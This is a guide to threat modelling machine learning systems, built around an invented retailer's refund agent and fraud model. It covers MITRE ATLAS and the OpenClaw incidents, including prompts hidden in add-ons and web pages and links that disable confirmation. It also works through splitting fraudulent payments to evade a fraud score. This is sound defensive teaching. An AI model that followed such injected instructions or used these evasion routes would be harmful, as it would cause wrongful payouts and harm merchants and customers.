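# Threat modelling for deployed machine learning systems, and showing stakeholders how robust they are

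## The parts of a machine learning system and the terms of its security

Threat modelling is the branch of computer security that deals with who might attack a system, how they might do it, and what would follow if they succeeded. Its written result, the threat model, also records what an organisation is protecting and what attackers know and can change. Security teams have long drawn up threat models for ordinary software. The job is more complicated for machine learning models, because they get their behaviour from data and not from rules that a programmer wrote. An attacker can sometimes change what such a model does by choosing the data that reaches it, without breaking into anything.

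A machine learning system is the trained model together with the data, software, tools, people and suppliers it depends on in use. Some systems centre on a predictive model, which outputs a class or a score, such as the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Others are language-model applications, which are software built around a large language model. A large language model is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in reply. When the language model can also take actions through tools, such as looking up a record or sending money, the application is an agent.

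### Two invented systems

A hypothetical online retailer runs one of each. Its refund assistant is an agent built on a language model that the retailer buys from an outside provider. The assistant answers 20,000 customer emails a month, reads order records, and can refund up to £100 without approval.

The retailer's card-fraud model is a predictive model that its own staff trained on past payments. Criminals attempt £2m of card fraud against the retailer each year and the model stops 90% of it, so about £200,000 a year gets through. These figures are invented too.

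### From data collection to the action taken

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the life of an AI system into six stages: planning and design, data collection, model building, testing, deployment, and operation with monitoring. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, lists the data supply chain as a risk at all six stages and maliciously modified data as a risk from data collection onward. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, ends with a phase that is not in NIST's list, the disposal of the data and the model.

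Development of the card-fraud model starts with records of past payments, each labelled fraudulent or genuine. Fraudsters have already influenced these records, since a stolen-card payment that no cardholder disputed may be labelled genuine. The model learns its decision logic from the data, so, as the NSA points out, anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. The model is then trained using code libraries that mostly come from outside the retailer, and tested on payments that the staff held back.

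The finished model is a file, and someone who can replace that file in storage doesn't need to fool the model. Serving software gathers the details of each new payment, passes them to the model and gets back a score. A person chooses the threshold that determines whether a score leads to the payment being accepted, declined or sent to staff for review. An employee who secretly changes the threshold can let fraud through even while the model works as designed. When the retailer retrains the model on newer payments, the whole process starts again, and the retailer should repeat the testing.

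The refund assistant has a different shape, because the retailer never holds its model. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, divide a bought-in language-model service into five layers:

- Model supply: the training data, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and any customised versions.
- Inference runtime: the provider's servers, which process requests from many customers at once.
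- Interface: the gateway that checks who is calling, limits use and counts the bill.
- Context assembly: the retailer's own software, which puts together the text the model will work on from the retailer's instructions, the customer's email and the order record.
- Output and downstream use: the reply that goes out and the refund that leaves the account.

With an ordinary public service, the provider controls the first three layers, and the retailer can do little about them on its own. Zhou and colleagues reviewed cryptographic and hardware protections against a dishonest provider, and a customer could adopt none of them without the provider's cooperation.

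A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. Some of the refund assistant's boundaries are easy to picture, such as those between the retailer and its provider and between the provider and its suppliers. The boundary within the text sent to the model is more difficult. The retailer's instructions should outrank the customer's email, and the email should outrank a third party's document. But the model receives all of this text as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and nothing in current models enforces this ranking.

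### Why the model is only one target

Many security problems around deployed models are ordinary. The examples in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) include three that an attacker could exploit without any knowledge of machine learning. The first is an inference server (the program that runs a model and answers requests) left without authentication, which lets a stranger use up expensive computing time, copy the models or tamper with them. The second is a configuration file, accidentally exposed on the web, that contains an organisation's keys to its model provider. The third is a compromised software library that puts malicious code in the path of every request.

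*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes a comment that the vulnerability lies in the AI system and not in the model. That is an overstatement, since several attacks exploit the model itself, but it is a fair correction to researchers' focus on the model. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, 44.2% concentrated on whether the model behaves as it should. Three other concerns together accounted for 13.3%: whether customers get the model they pay for, availability and cost, and accountability. The real imbalance is probably larger, because the reviewers only sampled the literature on model behaviour but tried to collect everything on the neglected topics.

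NIST's own taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has a similar gap by design. It covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity. It is a good source of shared terms, but a team that used it as a complete checklist would miss the server without a password.

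### How to describe an attacker

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability.

An attacker usually has one of three goals. An attack on availability makes the system slow, unreliable or useless for everyone, for instance by flooding the refund assistant with emails that take a lot of computation to process. An attack on integrity leaves the system running but makes it produce the output the attacker wants, such as an accepted payment on a stolen card. An attack on confidentiality extracts something secret, such as a customer's order history, the training data, or the model. Vassilev and colleagues call these privacy attacks. For models that generate text or images, they add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting the model to produce material that its owner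 has tried to block.

An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, such as a former employee who remembers which payment details the fraud model uses but has no copy of it.

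Capability is what the attacker can change. For a predictive model, that might include the training records, their labels, the model's parameters, the source code, or the inputs the model receives in use, but often the attacker can only send queries. For a language-model application, the attacker may also control outside material that the model will read, such as a web page or an attached invoice. An attacker can have knowledge without capability. For example, an employee may be able to read every parameter of the fraud model but not alter any of them.

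Academic papers tend to assume that attackers have more access than they do in practice, a 2023 survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues suggests. About a third of respondents (32.8%) let outsiders both query their model and see its outputs, and a quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access to anything. Only 4.1% reported the access that white-box evasion requires, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion. However, Grosse and colleagues recruited respondents through social media and personal contacts, and left out people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT. They also asked about access that companies grant, so the results reveal little about insiders or thieves. Nearly half the respondents (48.1%) took a third party's model and trained it further, so an attacker might reach their systems through the supplier without touching the respondents' own data.

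A white-box test is still worth running where the team can do it, because it shows the worst case. Attackers can also learn secret details of a model over time, sometimes by querying it.

### The classes of attack

- Evasion: changing an input so that a deployed model misjudges it. A fraudster might split one large purchase into several small ones.
- Poisoning: changing training or reference data so that the model behaves wrongly later.
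- Backdoor: poisoning that acts only on a chosen trigger. The fraud model might work normally on every payment except those with a certain phrase in the delivery note, which makes the fault hard to find by ordinary testing.
- Model extraction: copying a model's behaviour by querying it. The copy may be the prize, or it may give the attacker something to practise on.
- Membership inference: working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. For a model trained on patients with a rare disease, membership alone gives away a diagnosis.
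- Prompt injection: text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or message the model reads.
- Jailbreak: a prompt by which a user gets a model to break its own safety rules.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. The difference matters for the refund assistant because a model's safety rules do not forbid paying a customer £80. An attacker can get a wrongful refund by prompt injection without a jailbreak, so the retailer can infer little about refunds from a provider's assurance that its model resists jailbreaks. Direct and indirect injection are harder to distinguish here than in a chat window, because a customer's email is both the user's request and a message the model reads. Hostile text that a third party planted in an attached document is clearly indirect.

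Any of these can also be an adaptive attack, meaning one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence it has to beat.

### Robustness and robustness claims

A system is robust if it keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate changes, from non-adversarial robustness, which concerns unintended ones such as noise, failing sensors, and data that drifts away from what the model learned on. For example, a fraud model will make different mistakes in December than in June because shopping habits change, whereas a fraudster deliberately looks for a payment that the model gets wrong. A model can cope well with the seasonal change and badly with the fraudster.

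The retailer may find it hard to tell a change in its mix of honest customers from a new fraud technique. Either or both could be the reason its model stops a smaller share of fraud in January than before.

Evidence about one kind of change does not carry over to another. Owotogbe and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that has to keep a minimum accuracy when its pictures contain a stated level of random noise: blur, fog and changes of lighting each need tests of their own. So "the model is robust" is not yet a statement that anyone can check. A robustness claim is. It says that a named system keeps to stated behaviour under stated conditions, and it includes an acceptance criterion, the result, fixed before testing, that counts as good enough. For the card-fraud model a claim might read:

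> The current card-fraud model will stop at least 90% of attempted fraud by value without declining a larger share of genuine payments than it does today. This holds when fraudsters vary the amount, timing and delivery address of their purchases and can see only whether a payment went through.

The acceptance criterion needs both halves, because a model that declined every payment would stop all fraud but also block every legitimate payment. If the tests come out at 88%, the claim fails. Fixing the number beforehand keeps the team from deciding afterwards that 88% is good enough. The claim doesn't cover an insider who can read the model, or the December shoppers. Each would need a separate claim.

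Robustness evidence is anything that helps to judge a claim, such as test results, logs, monitoring, analyses and documentation. An assurance case is the structured argument that connects this evidence to the claim. The evidence rarely amounts to proof. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine learning algorithms lack security proofs like those available for parts of cryptography, and that most defences are used because they seem to work. Evidence also becomes outdated. ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new version of the model and to test its security again, which is harder for the retailer when its provider updates the model on the provider's own servers.

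### Who needs the results

The security team does the testing, but other people have to act on it.

| Who | The decision they face |
|---|---|
| Product owner | Whether to release the system, restrict it (by lowering the £100 limit, say) or hold it back |
| Board | Whether to accept the residual risk or pay for more controls |
| Customer | Whether to trust the retailer with orders and card details |
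| Regulator | Whether the retailer has met its legal duties, and whether to step in |
| Insurer | Whether to cover losses from an attack, at what price and with what exclusions |

Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place and that someone must accept. The board cannot avoid that decision by asking for more controls, and ETSI warns organisations to expect a higher level of risk to remain in AI systems whatever controls they apply. Under the ETSI standard, developers must tell the organisation running a system about threats they cannot resolve, and that organisation must tell its users.

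Regulators are likely to ask for the threat model itself. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the EU's AI Act into questions for companies that use language models in hiring, including which internal and external attackers and which routes of attack the company has identified. The Act lists attacks to guard against: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. These duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which may well not include a refund assistant. A provider that breaches them risks a fine of up to €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Owotogbe and colleagues.

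## How to build a threat model, step by step

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement of principles by security practitioners, reduces the work to four questions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* lists them: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team has done enough. For a machine learning system, a team can work through them in seven steps:

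1. Fix the scope and list the assets, meaning everything of value that needs protection.
2. Draw how data moves through the system.
3. Mark the trust boundaries on the drawing.
4. List the possible attackers, with their motives and budgets.
5. Ask at each boundary what can go wrong.
6. Record the controls that already exist.
7. Give each threat an owner and a test.

### Who takes part

One person usually doesn't know enough to build a threat model alone. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the developer who built the models and the person in charge of security at each of 28 organisations. Many of the security analysts expected the algorithms in popular toolkits such as TensorFlow to withstand manipulation already. The researchers call this a mismatch with reality, and a developer in the same meeting might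 have corrected it.

For the refund assistant, the retailer needs these people in the room:

- The product owner, who knows what the assistant is for and which losses would hurt.
- The developer of the software around the model, who knows how data really moves, including the shortcuts that never reached the documentation.
- The person who chose the model, who knows its weak points and what the provider can change without asking.
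- A security specialist, who knows how attackers work and runs the meeting.
- Someone from customer service, who knows which tricks customers already try on human staff.
- Whoever manages the provider's contract, who knows what the provider has promised.

The card-fraud model needs a fraud analyst in place of the customer-service worker, and the data scientist who trained it.

### Scope, assets and data flows

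OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people use through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack. Its public *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* opens with a table that lists components, such as the program that runs the agent and the gateway that checks who is connecting, and marks whether each is in scope. The retailer can make a similar table. The mailbox, the software that assembles the text, the order database, the refund tool and the provider's service are in scope. The warehouse system is out of scope because the assistant cannot reach it, and the team should record that reason because a later reader may otherwise assume that someone checked the system.

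The refund assistant's obvious assets are the money it can pay out and the customers' order records. Others are easier to forget. Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* presents a grid with eight classes of AI asset, which he designed with Sounil Yu. One class is the identities under which agents act. The refund assistant has its own account on the order database, and a thief with that account's password could get into the database without tricking the assistant. Another class is the traffic between an organisation and its AI services, which here means every customer email sent to the provider.

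No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a book chapter that works through two example systems, suggests starting the drawing from an AI bill of materials, which is an inventory of the system's components. The drawing uses boxes for the components, arrows for the data that moves between them, and dashed lines for the trust boundaries. The refund assistant is similar to one of the chapter's diagrams, which shows a model that users reach only through an interface. For the assistant, an email arrives in the mailbox, the retailer's software looks up the order and assembles the text, the provider's model returns a reply and perhaps a request for a refund, and the refund tool makes the payment. The team can check the drawing by following one real email through the logs.

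The card-fraud model needs the chapter's other kind of diagram, which shows the development environment as well as the live one. Data scientists often work under loose controls and may, for example, type access keys straight into their notebooks (the documents in which they write and run code). The finished model file then moves from that environment into the live one, where it is used to decide on payments. A diagram of the live system alone would leave out the point where someone could swap the file.

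### Where trust changes

The No Starch chapter sorts components into three zones. The user is in the low-trust zone, the interface that checks requests in the medium-trust zone, and the databases and model in the high-trust zone, where the organisation can reasonably assume the data is accurate.

That last assumption fails for the refund assistant. The retailer owns the order database, but the customer wrote the delivery note stored in it. If the customer typed an instruction to the model into that note at checkout, it would reach the model weeks later as part of the retailer's own records. So the team should mark trust by who wrote the data, not where it is stored. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, found the same fault in OpenClaw. The agent's memory kept web pages, user commands and the output of third-party add-ons in the same form, with no record of how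 far to trust each.

### Attackers, motives and budgets

An attacker's budget is the money, time and skill they will put into an attack. Criminals will put in a lot when the potential gain is large. In a case from the No Starch chapter, a gang set up a fake hotel, with a lobby and working room service, to break into a chief executive's computer through the Wi-Fi. Almost a year later, the gang used his email account to order transfers worth millions of dollars.

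An £80 refund is too small to justify an elaborate attack, but a dishonest customer might spend an evening rewording emails to get one, and other people can easily copy any wording that works. The retailer should list that customer separately from an organised group that would reuse the wording across hundreds of accounts. It should also list an outsider who plants text in documents, an employee with access to the settings, an intruder at the provider, and a vandal who only wants to stop the service.

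Lack of skill is becoming a poor reason to rule out an attacker. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled users used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. The difference was this small because the AI could do technical work for people who didn't know how. Anthropic could only study attackers it had caught, and it chose cases with enough detail to analyse, so the averages may not hold for attackers in general. They are still a reason not to dismiss a threat as too difficult for a customer to carry out.

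### Methods for finding what can go wrong

At each boundary, the team needs some way to prompt its imagination. The oldest widely used method is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created in 1999 and Microsoft popularised. Its name is made up of the initials of six kinds of threat:

- Spoofing: pretending to be someone else, such as a customer whose address the attacker forges.
- Tampering: changing data or code without permission, such as the assistant's instructions.
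- Repudiation: denying an action when no record can prove it. If the logs don't show why the assistant paid, the retailer cannot settle a dispute.
- Information disclosure: revealing data to someone who should not have it.
- Denial of service: making the system unavailable, for instance by flooding the mailbox.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining powers that the attacker should not have, as when the text of an email sets off a refund.

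A team that asks all six questions at every boundary will find most of the ordinary weaknesses around a model. It may miss poisoning and membership inference, because their categories (tampering and information disclosure, respectively) are unlikely to bring them to mind. STRIDE's inventors also designed it for predictable software, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A developer can prevent a classic database attack with a known coding practice, but prompt injection exploits a language model's basic function, acting on text, and probably has no complete cure. The team can still record prompt injection under STRIDE, but it should expect to measure how often the attack works rather than mark it as fixed.

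*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, which Microsoft engineers published in 2019, lists questions for AI systems, such as how a team would know if someone had tampered with its training data and whether the model trains on data that users supply. These questions suit the card-fraud model because its labels depend partly on which payments cardholders dispute. The guidance predates today's agents, so a team using it for the refund assistant would have to add its own questions about tools.

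OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes top-ten lists of risks for machine learning and for language-model applications. They are quick to read and help a team notice common problems it has overlooked. Karagjaur (2025) argues in *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* that the list for language models collects the leading risks but is not a full threat model. It cannot include anything specific to one business, such as a £100 limit that applies to each refund but not to the day's total. The numbering also differs between lists. The No Starch chapter tags data poisoning with a different number from each of three OWASP lists, so a number is ambiguous without the name and year of its list.

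Attack trees work backwards from a goal. The team writes the goal at the top, the ways to reach it underneath, and the steps that each way needs below those. Part of a tree for the refund assistant might look like this:

- Get a refund that is not due, by any one of these routes:
  - Trick the assistant: cite a real order, write text that overrides the retailer's instructions, and keep the sum under £100.
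  - Raise the limit: get an employee's password, then edit the refund tool's settings.
  - Deceive a person: ask for more than £100, then send the member of staff who approves it a false photograph of damage.

The tree makes it easier to see which route needs the fewest resources and where one control would block several routes. A team will still overlook any goal it doesn't write at the top, and a tree for a whole system soon grows too large to use. The method is best saved for the two or three worst outcomes.

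MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, is a threat-modelling method for AI agents. It divides a system into seven layers: the underlying models, data operations, the agent's software framework, deployment and infrastructure, monitoring and evaluation, security and compliance, and the wider world of agents and users. The team looks for threats in each layer and then for attacks that cross layers, such as a planted document that leads to a payment. The method is useful where several agents exchange messages. The refund assistant is a single agent with very few tools, so analysing some of the layers would add paperwork but reveal few threats. MAESTRO is also of little use for the card-fraud model.

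There is little evidence about which method helps a team find the most threats. Karagjaur built a threat model for language-model systems that starts from their assets, and drew 13 classes of attack and 24 variants from 45 published sources. He then compared the threat model with a system based on Mistral Small 3.1, a language model that anyone can download, and scored the threat model's completeness at 0.93 out of 1. The score measures how well his list of assets matched a real system (six of the seven matched fully). It doesn't show whether a team using his method would find more threats than a team using STRIDE.

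Without such comparisons, it makes sense to combine methods that miss different threats. The retailer could use STRIDE at every boundary, then check the results against a catalogue of attacks on AI, and draw an attack tree for wrongful refunds.

### MITRE ATLAS

In 2020 there was no such catalogue. Only five of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One analyst worried mostly about phishing and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Most of the organisations lacked suitable tools, though the paper reports this as 25 of 28 in one place and 22 of 25 in another.

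The researchers also asked which single attack would harm each organisation most. Ten answers were poisoning and six were model theft. Nobody chose an attack on the machine learning supply chain or on software dependencies, although 26 of the 28 organisations built their systems with third-party frameworks or services. The sample left out start-ups and leaned towards security-conscious organisations, so the average company may have been even less prepared.

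Kumar and colleagues proposed a shared repository of attacks, preferably as an extension of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods intruders use against ordinary computer systems. MITRE and Microsoft released a first version that October, and MITRE relaunched it in 2021 as ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems.

ATLAS is a table whose columns are tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting into the system or stealing data. Each column lists techniques for achieving that aim, some of which are divided into sub-techniques. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, 14 of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK. The two new ones are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers how an attacker reaches the model, from sending it queries to holding its weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as building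 a copy of the model to practise on.

Case studies show how attackers combine these techniques into a whole attack. In one, Microsoft's internal attack team queried a model that allocated cloud computing resources until the team could build a working copy. The team then found inputs that fooled the copy and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. MITRE also describes an attack on a tax authority's face-recognition system that led to losses of more than $77m.

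MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS site with 30 techniques and 13 case studies. By September 2025, it had 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). The data file for the 27 May 2026 release contains 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). EC-Council, a training company, counts 170 techniques. CyberDefenders' figures explain the gap, since including sub-techniques brings the total to about 170. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now issues updates every month, so anyone who quotes a total should give the release.

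To use the table, a team goes through the tactics and asks what an attacker could do with the access its system allows. The card-fraud model returns only whether a payment is accepted or declined, so copying it takes longer than if it returned the score. ATLAS does not show which techniques matter most to the team's business. The team needs another source for the ordinary methods of card criminals, such as the Fight Fraud Framework, a separate MITRE catalogue described in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*.

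ATLAS is also limited to attacks that someone has carried out or shown to work. Vishal Thakur of the software company Atlassian started a catalogue called PR3TACK for plausible techniques that nobody has yet seen attackers use. According to Help Net Security's *PR3TACK preemptive framework maps threats before attackers use them* (2026), one entry describes attackers who set themselves up as trusted vendors to gain a long-term foothold. The catalogue is at version 0.1 and covers cybersecurity in general, so for now it is more a source of ideas than a checklist.

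### How MITRE mapped attacks on OpenClaw

MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, which it published in February 2026, shows what a team can do with ATLAS beyond ticking off techniques. MITRE took four incidents that security researchers had reported in the previous weeks and broke each into steps:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. He could read the passwords and keys for connected services in a configuration file, and then take over the agent's software environment by typing requests into its chat window.
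- Researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill, an add-on for OpenClaw, and put it on a public registry. They exploited flaws in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.
- A researcher built a web link that, with one click, changed the agent's configuration, switched off the request for the user's confirmation, and ran commands on the user's computer.
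- Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer put hidden instructions in a web page. When the agent read the page it ran a script, which added lasting instructions to the agent's later prompts and let the attacker send it new commands from a remote server.

MITRE then drew all the steps on one graph. Paths with very different starting points passed through the same few techniques: direct and indirect prompt injection, getting the agent to use its tools, and changing its configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls these chokepoint techniques because attackers rely on them. A control at a chokepoint can interrupt several attacks, including some that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a filter for one malicious web page interrupts only the attack that uses that page.

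Four incidents are a small sample, and all four came from researchers, who may prefer striking attacks to profitable ones. MITRE treats the most common techniques as a guide to the most likely weaknesses, which is reasonable for OpenClaw but uncertain for a different agent. Finding a chokepoint in the graph also does not guarantee a remedy. MITRE listed the countermeasure for one chokepoint, changes to the agent's configuration, as still under investigation.

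For the refund assistant, the chokepoint is the refund tool. An attacker could get in through a customer's email, an attached document or a delivery note, but none of these routes can produce a wrongful refund without using that tool.

### Controls, owners and tests

The team should record a control only after someone has confirmed that it exists and where it acts. If the £100 limit is only a sentence in the assistant's instructions, text in a customer's email could lead the model to ignore it, whereas nothing the model writes can change a limit enforced by the refund tool's code.

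Each threat then needs a named owner with the authority to change the relevant part of the system. "The security team" is too vague. An empty cell in the governance column of Zeltser's grid suggests that nobody is responsible for that kind of asset. Each threat also needs a test that could show the control failing.

The retailer's threat model might contain the following entries. The controls are invented, as the retailer is.

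| Entry point | Attacker | Access needed | Goal | Consequence | Existing control | Test needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of an email | Dishonest customer | An email account and a past order | A refund that is not due | Up to £100 lost each time; others copy the wording | Refund tool blocks sums over £100 without approval | Send emails that contain instructions and count the wrongful refunds |
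| Attached document | Outsider | A file that a customer will forward | A fraudulent link in the assistant's reply | Customer trusts the link and loses money | None | Plant instructions in attachments and inspect the replies |
| Delivery note in the order record | Dishonest customer | One purchase | A refund, through text that looks like the retailer's own data | Same loss, harder to trace | Same £100 limit | Place test orders with instructions in the note |
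| Sender's address | Someone who knows the customer | The customer's address and order number | The customer's order history | Leak of personal data | Software compares the address with the order | Send requests from forged addresses |
| Refund tool's settings | Employee | Permission to edit them | A higher limit for an accomplice | Large refunds without approval | Password, but no second person checks changes | Attempt an unapproved change |
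| Provider's service | Intruder or employee at the provider | The provider's servers | Copies of emails, or a model that behaves differently | Leak affecting many customers; wrongful refunds | Contract terms | Repeat the refund tests after each model update; ask for evidence of access controls |
| Mailbox | Vandal or extortionist | Many email accounts | To stop the service | Customers wait and the computing bill rises | Limit on emails from each sender | Flood a test copy from many addresses |

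The table already shows some of the work needed. The £100 limit caps each refund, but a hundred wrongful refunds of £80 would cost £8,000 without anyone seeing them. A daily limit in the refund tool would reduce that loss however the instructions got in. The tool's developer could be responsible for that change, while the contract manager is responsible for the provider's entry, because only the provider can show who has access to its servers.

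### Common failures

Some teams' threat models cover only the machine learning model, drawn as one box with an arrow in and an arrow out. Their lists then include only threats that come through the prompt. Such a list would have missed the open OpenClaw control panels, which a stranger could find without crafting a prompt.

Other teams copy their list of threats from a catalogue. They keep the catalogue's wording, and nobody can say where an attacker would get in or which asset would be harmed. Often the same threat appears two or three times under different names. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, recommends ATLAS partly because it has seen teams without a shared vocabulary overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Threat modelling with a shared vocabulary can also become a checkbox exercise if the team starts from the catalogue and never draws its own system. A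 simple check is to ask the team for one entry that could apply only to its own business.

A team that assumes an all-knowing attacker will enter "full" in every row of the access column, rate every threat as critical, and have no grounds for deciding which to address first. The survey by Grosse and colleagues suggests that such access is rare. A refund assistant, for example, is more likely to lose money to a customer with a few hours to spare than to an attacker with full access.

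Suppliers are easy to leave out of a threat model because they don't come to the meeting. The diagram may stop at the edge of the organisation or show the provider as a box with no owner, and nobody in the room knows who would hear about a change to the model. The 2020 interviewees also overlooked suppliers. None of them chose the supply chain, and some expected their machine learning provider to handle security for them. The attacks on OpenClaw through its add-ons show how much an outside component can do once an agent trusts it.

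Finally, many threat models are never revised. Signs of this are a date older than the current model or a drawing that omits a tool the assistant now uses. The retailer should review its threat model whenever it adds a tool or data source, changes the model, or suffers an attack, and whenever the published catalogues change in a way that affects its system. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December, so a retailer that finished its threat model in the summer has new material to compare it with.

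## Attacks on classifiers and scoring models

A fraudster with a stolen card profits when the card-fraud model gives the payment too low a score. The simplest way to get a low score is evasion, which needs no access beyond the retailer's checkout page. Two other attacks on predictive models, model extraction and membership inference, reveal confidential information through the model's outputs.

### Evasion as a search for a cheap change

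An attacker starts with an input that the model judges correctly and looks for a change that flips the output at a bearable cost. Researchers usually write this as an optimisation problem:

> choose δ to maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input as a list of numbers, δ is the change, f is the model and y is the correct answer. The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is. The size of the change is at most ε, and can be measured as the largest change to any single number or as the straight-line distance between the original input and the new one.

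A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each number in the input would affect the loss. The attacker takes a step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, scales the change back if it exceeds the limit, and repeats. A black-box attacker who can see scores can estimate the gradient by making small changes and comparing the results. One who sees only the final decision can start from an input that already passes and gradually move it towards the one they want. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model and develop attacks against it that may work on the real one.

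The limit on the size of a change makes most sense for images, because a person would still give a picture the same label after a change too small to see. There is no equivalent threshold for changes to a payment.

### The fraud score, worked through

Suppose the card-fraud model used only three details of a payment, with these invented weights:

> logit = −2 + 0.004 × amount in pounds + 1.5 if the device is new + 1.0 if the payment is foreign

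The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)) turns the logit into a probability of fraud. A logit of zero gives 50%, and the retailer declines any payment that scores 50% or more.

A £900 foreign payment from a new device has a logit of −2 + 3.6 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 4.1, or a score of 98%, so the retailer declines it. A £150 foreign payment from a known device has a logit of −2 + 0.6 + 1.0 = −0.4, or a score of 40%, so it goes through. Six such payments add up to the same £900. The fraudster could also reach £900 with four payments of £225, because foreign payments from a known device go through if they are below £250.

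The gradient of this logit is the list of weights. It shows that switching to a known device lowers the score as much as taking £375 off the price (1.5 ÷ 0.004), but not how hard either change is for the fraudster. Splitting an order means more parcels to collect. Getting a known device may mean taking over a customer's account, and the fraudster needs one here because a foreign payment from a new device scores 62% even at £1. If a foreign bank issued the card, the fraudster may have no way to make the payment look domestic.

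Now suppose a tester sets ε at 10, so no input can change by more than 10. The least suspicious payment within that limit is an £890 domestic one from a known device. It still scores 83%, so the tester concludes that the model is robust. But the fraudster cut the amount by £750, which the limit excludes. The limit also allows impossible changes. Unless the tester restricts the device value to 0 or 1, an attack program can set it to −9 and report a successful evasion. Putting all the inputs on a common scale would stop a £1 change from counting the same as a new device, but the tester would still be measuring how far the inputs move rather than what the changes cost the fraudster.

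Vassilev and colleagues describe the same problem in computer security, where two research groups found that attack methods designed for images produced infeasible examples. A more realistic version of the fraudster's problem is:

> choose the cheapest available change such that the score stays below 50% and the fraud still pays

The last condition matters in other fields too. A phishing page (a fake login page that steals passwords) has to get past the detector and then convince a person. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 participants phishing pages that had evaded a real detector. Some pages tricked most participants.

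### Defences against evasion

If the retailer lowered its threshold to 40%, the £150 payment would score a fraction of a point too high and be declined, and the fraudster would need seven payments instead of four to take £900. But the retailer would also decline honest domestic customers who spend between about £400 and £500 on their own devices, all of whom it accepts today.

Changing what the model measures works better in this example. If the first input were the card's total spending over the past day, and the weights stayed the same, the fraudster's second £150 payment would count as £300 and score 55%, so only the first would get through. However, the model would also stop a traveller's second purchase if they bought two presents in one afternoon, and it would miss a fraudster who made one payment on each of six stolen cards.

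Adversarial training means generating evasive inputs during training and teaching the model the right answer for them. Vassilev and colleagues count it among three classes of defence that have held up. The other two offer mathematical guarantees within stated limits. All three involve a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and all need extra computing. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) reports that this extra computing can be 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training. A small fraud model needs little computing to train, so the retailer would worry more about accuracy. If it trained the model on many split payments labelled as fraud, the model might start to decline ordinary small purchases from abroad.

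Raff and colleagues prefer defences outside the model. An organisation can put a barrier in front of the model, such as registration with a credit card, or add rules that people have written and checked. It can also retrain the model regularly so that an attack prepared over weeks stops working. As a barrier, the retailer could make the customer confirm a doubtful payment in their bank's app. The fraudster would then need the victim's phone as well as the card, but some honest customers would give up at that step.

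### Model extraction

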